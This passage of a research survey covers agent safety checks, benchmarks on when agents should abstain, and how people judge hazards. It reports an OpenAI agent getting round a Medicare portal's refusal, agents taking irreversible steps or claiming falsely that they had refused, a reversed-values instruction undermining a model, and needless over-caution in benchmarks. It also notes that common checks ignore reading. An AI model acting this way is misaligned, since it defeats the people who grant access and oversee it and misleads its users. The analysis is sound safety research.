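Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, turn reversibility into a check that runs before each action. For every tool that changes something, a person writes down which other tool reverses it and how well. An exact inverse gets a score equal to the writer's confidence in it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Some inverses count only if a stated condition holds at the time. If reversing the action leaves a loss behind, such as a cancellation fee, the score is

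confidence × (1 − loss).

Actions that permanently use something up or have effects outside the system score 0. A sequence of actions gets the score of its weakest step, and the check blocks anything below 0.80. Suppose the writer is 95% confident that cancelling a booking reverses it, and rates the fee as a loss of 0.1. The score is then 0.855, and the agent may book. If the writer rates the fee at 0.2, the score falls to 0.76 and the check blocks the booking. The writer's rating of the fee is a value judgement, supplied in advance as one number.

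Kang and colleagues tested the check with six models acting as customer service agents in simulated companies. The reward ran from 0 to 1 and measured how well the agents did their tasks.

| Company | Models that improved | Range of changes in average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 4 of 6 | −0.12 to +0.18 |
| Retailer | 1 of 6 | −0.24 to +0.03 |
| Telecoms | 3 of 6 | −0.06 to +0.05 |

The airline had no tools with exact inverses. When Kang and colleagues removed every other kind of inverse for one model, the check blocked nearly every change, and the average reward still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 when all the relations were in place. The two versions ran separately and their margins of error overlap, so the gains at the airline don't show that using reversibility as a proxy works better than refusing almost every change. Weak agents may have made so many bad changes that blocking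 changes at random would have helped.

At the retailer, the check mostly refused returns, exchanges and cancellations. These have effects outside the company's system, but customers have good reasons to ask for them. As in the omelette problem, an action can be irreversible without being harmful. A check on the tool alone would treat permanently deleting 4,000 temporary files the same as permanently deleting 4,000 family photographs, since both are equally irreversible. Kang and colleagues did not record which of the refused actions would have harmed anyone, so their results don't show how often the check raised a false alarm or prevented harm.

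### Noticing a reason to stop

The check in POLAR works from outside the agent, whereas *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents notice for themselves when they should not act. It uses 263 pairs of tasks that, like the paired maze scenes, differ in a single detail. The agent should go ahead in one version and refuse or ask in the other, where something makes acting wrong, such as missing information, a failed tool or two records that contradict each other. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

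The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right. On average, the models acted correctly in 80.6% of the cases where they should have acted, but held back in only 59.1% of the cases where they should have.

Some failures involved steps that would have been hard to reverse. When asked to cancel a flight and book another, seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Three models tried to transfer $5 million from a simulated bank account and failed only because the account didn't contain enough money. In 2.6% of the runs where the agent should have held back, it took the action and then told the user that it had refused.

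The models seem to have made little use of irreversibility as a warning sign. In cases where they should have held back, they refused 63% of the time when the task involved changing something and 62% of the time when it only asked for information. Where the reason to stop came to light only during the task, the agent had already seen it in 74% of the failed runs and carried on, so a lack of information does not explain most of those failures.

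A fairly simple rule would have prevented the flight cancellations. If an agent had been told to confirm a replacement before giving up anything it could not get back, it would have found the contradiction while the customer still had a seat. It would not have needed to know why the customer was travelling.

### The Medicare statistics portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. According to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*, OpenAI was training its models to answer questions about Australian health data and government spending. When the portal denied the agent's request for information, the agent got round the restriction. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that Prime Minister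 Anthony Albanese said the access happened on 18 June.

As far as anyone has established, no patients were harmed. Australian officials said they did not believe the agent had reached personal medical information, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the portal held aggregated statistics, not individual records. OpenAI's own review found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese said there was no evidence so far of a wider compromise of the network, though the official investigation was continuing.

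The Australian government lost control over who could see files it had chosen not to publish, and it had to set up a task force and a forensic investigation. OpenAI learned of the access in August but did not notify the government until 10 September, when it wrote to a general inbox. Albanese objected to both the access and the delay, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on emails and texts that reveal worries in Canberra. Although the harm to patients was small, the hazard may still have been large when the agent acted. Expected loss depends on what the files might have contained, and the agent may not have had that information before it opened them.

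The proxies would probably have responded as follows.

| Proxy | Likely response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Physical damage | No alarm | Nobody was hurt and nothing broke |
| Irreversibility | No alarm | Opening a file leaves it as it was |
| Unfamiliarity | Unclear | An agent doing research opens unfamiliar pages all the time |
| Task failure | An alarm at the refusal, but none afterwards | Getting in may have helped the agent to answer its question |
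| Permission | Alarm | The portal had turned the request down |

As with the clinic's stolen records, the entry for irreversibility would change if the designers' description of the world included what each party knows. But reading a public web page would then count as permanent too, so the agent would have to treat every page it opened as a possible hazard.

A permission check would have raised the alarm only if it covered reading as well as changing things. SABench's program ignores everything an agent reads. POLAR checks only the tools that change something, and so does the automatic check in AgentAbstain, which leaves a language model to judge the agent's final reply. Waghmare and Sufi put ordinary reading tools at the lowest level of their scale and suggest letting agents use them freely. An agent could therefore have opened the Medicare files without triggering any of these basic checks.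 The designers had good reason to leave reading out, because office work and research would stop if an agent had to ask before opening each message, but in doing so they treated reading as harmless.

Benchmark results always depend on a decision like this. Researchers can run thousands of trials, change one detail at a time and report a rate, but the rate covers only what they chose to count as harm before the agents started. Incident reports don't require that choice. The Australian government's reaction is direct evidence that someone minded, and no researcher had to predict it. But an incident report cannot give a rate. Officials said the agent's use of three other Australian government websites was authorized, but one portal out of four is weak evidence of how often agents get round restrictions. Nobody has published how many times similar agents met a refusal and stopped. Reports also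 cover only the incidents that someone notices, and the government's own systems did not detect this one.

In SABench, the agent needs permission from the user who gives the instructions. At the Medicare portal, the people who gave the agent its task wanted an answer, but the agent needed permission from the agency that ran the website. Even a careful list of the user's wishes would have missed this. The agency had already made its wishes known by refusing the request, and an agent could follow a simple rule against looking for another way in after a refusal. It would still have to distinguish a refusal from a fault, because overloaded websites also turn away legitimate visitors, and retrying a minute later is then usually harmless.

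## Studies of what people judge hazardous and how well language models predict it

A rule that an agent must not look for another way in after being refused access helps only because somebody anticipated that case. In cases nobody anticipated, the agent could try to predict whether the people affected would consider the situation hazardous. This can work only to the extent that people agree, and it takes little effort only if a machine can learn what they think without asking them about every situation.

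### How people rate risks

Psychologists have measured these judgements since the 1970s. Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1978), in *How safe is safe enough?*, set out to explain why some technologies and activities alarm people more than others. In surveys of this kind, people rate how risky each item is and then rate its characteristics, usually these nine: whether people take on the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it, whether they understand it, whether scientists understand it, whether it is new, whether death comes at once or later, whether it kills one person at a time or many together, how fatal it is, and how much dread it causes. Researchers then look for groups of characteristics whose ratings rise and fall together, and have traditionally found two such groups, or factors, which they call "dread" and "unknown".

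The risk ratings do not simply follow the number of deaths. Car crashes kill and injure many more people each year than nuclear power does, yet nuclear power often feels less safe. People may be wrong about the numbers. Researchers asked American students and members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, how often 41 causes of death occur. The answers showed signs of availability bias, a tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. But people may also mind some deaths more than others. A reactor accident could kill many people at once, as could the medicine with a tiny chance of a million deaths. Someone who knew the statistics could still dread such an accident more than the same number of deaths in separate car crashes.

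In the expected-loss formula, the first explanation corresponds to an error in the probabilities P, and the second to part of the loss function ℓ. A machine that learned to reproduce people's risk ratings would learn both, but its designers would want only the second.

Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, repeated the survey with 1,004 sources of risk, from vaccination to artificial intelligence. Two combinations of the nine ratings accounted for almost 80% of the variation, but most of that came from the first, and the second explained barely more than the third, fourth or fifth. The first combination, mostly dread and deadliness, correlated at 0.82 with the average risk rating, so it accounted for about two thirds of the variation in that rating. Newness and lack of knowledge were at least as closely related to this first combination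 as to the second. The separate "unknown" factor therefore only partly replicated, and people may not separate unfamiliarity from dread as much as the older surveys suggested.

Averages also hide differences between people. *On the semantic representation of risk* (Wulff and Mata, 2022) asked people what they associated with risk. Older people and women gave more answers about threat, while younger people and men gave more about fortune. People who gave more threat answers also tended to describe themselves as less willing to take risks. According to the University of Basel's *How Society Thinks About Risk*, Dutch speakers linked risk somewhat more with threat and English speakers with finance, but the overall pattern was similar across languages. This is only indirect evidence about what people judge hazardous, because two people who associate "risk" with different things may still agree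 that a pan of hot oil is dangerous.

### Predicting the ratings from words

Hussain and his co-authors also tried to predict the average ratings from word embeddings, which give each word a list of numbers such that words with similar uses get similar lists. They fitted a formula to about 900 of the risks at a time and tested it on the remaining 100 or so.

| Information given to the formula | Variation in average risk ratings explained |
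|---|---|
| People's ratings of the nine characteristics | 81.8% |
| Embedding from free associations | 74.9% |
| Best embedding from ordinary text | 71.9% |
| Text and free associations together | 79.4% |
| Nine characteristics and free associations | 91.0% |

The free associations came from a study in which people saw a word and replied with the first words they thought of. Combined with ordinary text, these associations predicted the risk ratings about as well as the nine characteristics did, without anyone having to rate the new risks on those characteristics. *Predicting Risk Perception* had earlier used text to predict ratings for risks outside its sample. About 900 average ratings, a small amount of value information, were enough to extend the pattern to risks that were not used to fit the formula.

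However, these formulas score words rather than the situations a household robot has to judge. "Knife" gets the same score whether the knife is in a drawer or pointing at someone's hand.

### Undesirable instructions and likely injuries

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks test judgements about situations. To build the first version, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, 2025) started with ordinary pictures of homes and offices. One model suggested a change, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and another edited the picture. The first model then wrote instructions for the robot with good, bad or neutral results. It also turned reports from American hospital emergency departments into situations for a text-only set. In one situation, a man is slicing carrots on a mandoline and the instruction is to forget to use the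 guard. People voted on which instructions were undesirable.

On the injury scenarios, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4 Turbo each matched the human labels about 90% of the time, compared with 49% for random answers. Across the whole benchmark, Gemini matched the labels 83.6% of the time. Both models are now old. The injury set had only 163 human labels, so a difference of a few points between models would mean little.

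*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced a second version with 319 written injury scenarios. In one, a three-year-old has put a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth, and the proposed action is to tell the grandmother. Five people answered four questions about each scenario, and the researchers dropped scenarios on which too few of the five agreed.

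| Question | Accuracy of leading models |
|---|---|
| Which injury is most likely? | 92% on average |
| Is the possible injury severe? | 89% on average |
| How would the proposed action change the risk? | 74% at best |
| How severe would the likely injury be after the action? | 66% at best |

A model that always answered that the action would make no difference would have scored 38% on the third question. The models did better on severity, the question closest to a value judgement, than on the effects of an action, which are largely a matter of prediction. In these scenarios, they seem to have had more difficulty with P than with ℓ.

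Dropping the disputed scenarios is reasonable for a test that needs correct answers, but it removes the cases that would show where people differ, so the 89% applies to fairly clear cases. In a live demonstration by Sermanet and his co-authors, a model given written rules objected to cutting a banana because it was fragile, which was plainly wrong. It also objected to cutting an egg because an egg is a living thing, and some people would agree. People also seem to agree less about office work than about injuries, since SABench's annotators often disagreed about what a request allowed.

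Models are also much less accurate at recognising hazards from video than from text. In the tests by Jindal and colleagues, accuracy was 27 points lower on video for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 points lower for GPT-5, though the drop for Gemini 2.5 Pro was smaller. This matters for robots because they will have to recognise hazards like the child with the pill without a written description.

### Responding to a hazard

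*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, tests whether a model can recognise a hazard and decide what a robot should do about it. It has 1,092 tasks with a single image and 540 with a sequence of images. In the single-image tasks, the model must choose whether to go ahead, refuse, ask a question, or go ahead with precautions. It must also identify the risk and propose a suitable next step.

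Three experts relabelled 320 of these tasks without seeing the original answers, and they agreed closely. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.84 for single images and 0.81 for sequences. Their majority choice matched the original label 94% of the time for single images and 92% for sequences. But all of them were specialists in robotics and related fields, and a language model had drafted the answers that the original reviewers checked, so parents or nurses might agree with the labels less often.

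The table gives results for the single images. The last row shows a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, after further training on examples that Cui and colleagues prepared.

| Model | Right type of response | Also identified the risk | Also handled it properly | Went ahead without the care needed | Held back or added precautions needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 73% | 70% | 56% | 5% | 49% |
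| GPT-6 Astra | 71% | 68% | 56% | 7% | 42% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 46% | 42% | 37% | 65% | 2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, further trained | 79% | 68% | 52% | 7% | 17% |

When Claude Opus 5.5 chose the right type of response, it nearly always identified the risk too, but it proposed unsuitable handling in about a fifth of those cases. For example, a robot might recognise that a blade is pointing at someone but have no safe way to turn it round.

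The leading models rarely missed a hazard, but they were needlessly cautious in almost half of the harmless cases. The household robot that paused at every unfamiliar thing spent about 33 hours pausing for each hazard it avoided. With Claude Opus 5.5's error rates, it would spend about 17 hours per hazard and miss roughly one hazard in 20. This saving is smaller than one might expect from the 90% scores on ASIMOV. The saving in practice could be larger, because the benchmark contains few cases as easy to judge as a Christmas tree and because an unnecessary precaution often wastes less time than stopping.

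Language models may be more cautious than people in other settings too. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared two models' choices between lotteries with those of people in Sydney, Dhaka, Hong Kong and Nanjing. Both models avoided risk more than the people did. For Hong Kong and Nanjing, predictions were further from people's answers when the researchers used Chinese instead of English. Models may therefore predict human judgement less accurately for some groups than for others.

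The extra training reduced Qwen's misses from 65% to 7%, which shows that labelled examples can teach a small model a lot about hazards. But on the image sequences, the same training made it needlessly cautious in 72% of harmless cases, and it often called for a person when the robot could have recovered on its own.

### Naming a side effect and noticing one

Software agents' side effects are a harder test, because the requested work may look complete. For *AGENTHORIZON* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026), annotators wrote pairs of similar instructions and recorded themselves carrying out both on a computer. A recording paired with the other instruction always counts as a failure. Paired with its own instruction it should be a success, but reviewers kept only 523 of these 850 pairings because they could not resolve their doubts about the rest. Language models then judged whether each recording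 satisfied its instruction and, if not, what type of mistake it contained. A critical mistake means the main job was not done. A side effect means the job was done but something unrequested caused harm, risk or extra work. A misunderstanding is a wrong reading of some detail that harms nobody else.

The best judge, GPT-5.5, correctly labelled 77.7% of critical mistakes but only 24.1% of side effects. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly labelled 12.1% of side effects, and two other models labelled none correctly.

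In these figures, a judge got credit only if it both rejected the recording and chose the right label for the mistake. GPT-5.5 rejected far more of the recordings with side effects than it labeled correctly. On the harder part of the benchmark, it rejected 90% of the 301 failures and so accepted about 30. Even if all of those were among the 107 side effects in that part, it would still have rejected about 77 side effects, or 72%.

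The naming errors may still matter. A departure from the instruction is a side effect rather than a misunderstanding if it harms someone or creates work for them, so a judge that confuses the two may have detected the departure without recognizing why someone would mind. The labels may also be unreliable, because Lù and colleagues did not measure how often independent annotators agreed. Some judges missed the problem entirely. In one recording, the person finished the requested work and then posted to a staff-wide channel, which the instruction had not called for. Claude Opus 4.7 accepted this, while GPT-5.5 rejected it.

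When the researchers hid the instructions from one judge, it accepted nearly every recording, and its accuracy averaged over successes and failures was 49%. The two-loss proof predicts roughly this result, because the same recording can be a success or a failure depending on the instruction.

### Predicting a judgement and acting on it

Predicting what people will call dangerous is a factual skill that can be used to harm people as well as protect them. When Sermanet and colleagues told Gemini 1.5 Pro to treat good as bad and bad as good, its agreement with the human labels fell from 83.6% to 33.6%. Reversing every answer would have lowered agreement to 16.4%, so the model followed the instruction imperfectly, but one paragraph of text was enough to make it use much of what it had learned from people to contradict their judgments.

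Written rules reduced the damage done by the reversed instruction. With one very long set of rules, which the model had to obey whatever else it was told, agreement was 87.7% normally and 80.9% under the reversed instruction. With a much shorter set built around the idea of a good person, agreement fell from 88.8% to 61.3%. Applying a detailed rule, such as one against leaving a fenced area, doesn't depend on what the model classes as good, as applying a rule about good people does. But the long set ran to nearly 300,000 characters and would be slow for a robot to use and tedious for a person to check.

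An agent may also predict a hazard correctly and accept it. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) separates a model's beliefs about a risk from its decisions, because a test that records only decisions can't distinguish a model that misjudges a risk from one that prefers to take it. Most of the models it tested had a consistent attitude to risk across very different tasks. Two agents could therefore make the same prediction about a loose stair carpet, but one would stop to warn someone while the other carried on. In AgentAbstain, too, agents often carried on after seeing the reason to stop.

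If the predictions are good enough, the full-model claim could be true and its requirement still easy to meet. An agent might need a general model of what people care about, but a language model may already have learned most of one from ordinary text. The argument that value-laden categories are too complex to learn from examples is less worrying if the examples include much of what people have written about their lives. For instance, a language model's training data probably included text about cryonics, so it could predict that a frozen brain matters to someone without any label from the robot's designers. The designers would still have to make the agent act on that prediction, which is a different and possibly harder problem.

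Accurate predictions of average opinion would also be wrong for some individuals. Most people would throw away a dried bouquet, so a robot relying on those predictions would throw away the couple's wedding flowers. To avoid this, the robot would need to use what it knows about this couple, or ask them.

### Machines that learn without language

A world model trained only on video lacks this source of information about values. It may accurately predict that a toddler will reach the top of the stairs and fall, but its training data contains no text saying that people would mind.

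Video contains some evidence of what people care about, because it shows how they behave. *2COOOL* (AlShami, Rabinowitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of more than 200 dashcam videos of unusual things on the road, including kangaroos, wild boars and blowing plastic bags. People labelled every frame, and the collection records how the drivers reacted. A system could learn from this that drivers brake for a kangaroo and not for a bag. But drivers sometimes swerve to avoid bags too, and a system that copied them would copy their mistakes. It would also learn little about hazards that nobody in the videos reacted to in time.

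Even a model that could predict people's reactions would need someone to specify which reactions indicate danger, since people scream on roller coasters and stay quiet when they choke. Training a model only to predict may also make it discard the relevant detail, as happened with the block in the maze. Designers can provide the missing information through labels, demonstrations or example images like those in AnySafe, but each covers a limited range of situations.

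They could instead use a language model to check the world model's plans. This would give the robot access to far more knowledge about people, but the check would be only as good as the language model's perception of the scene, which the tests on video suggest can be poor. Robots also often need small models that can answer at once, and in the tests by Jindal and colleagues, GPT-5 mini was 20 points less accurate than GPT-5 at identifying the likely injury. A robot carrying soup past a crawling baby might have to choose between a quick answer from the small model and a better one that comes too late to prevent a spill.
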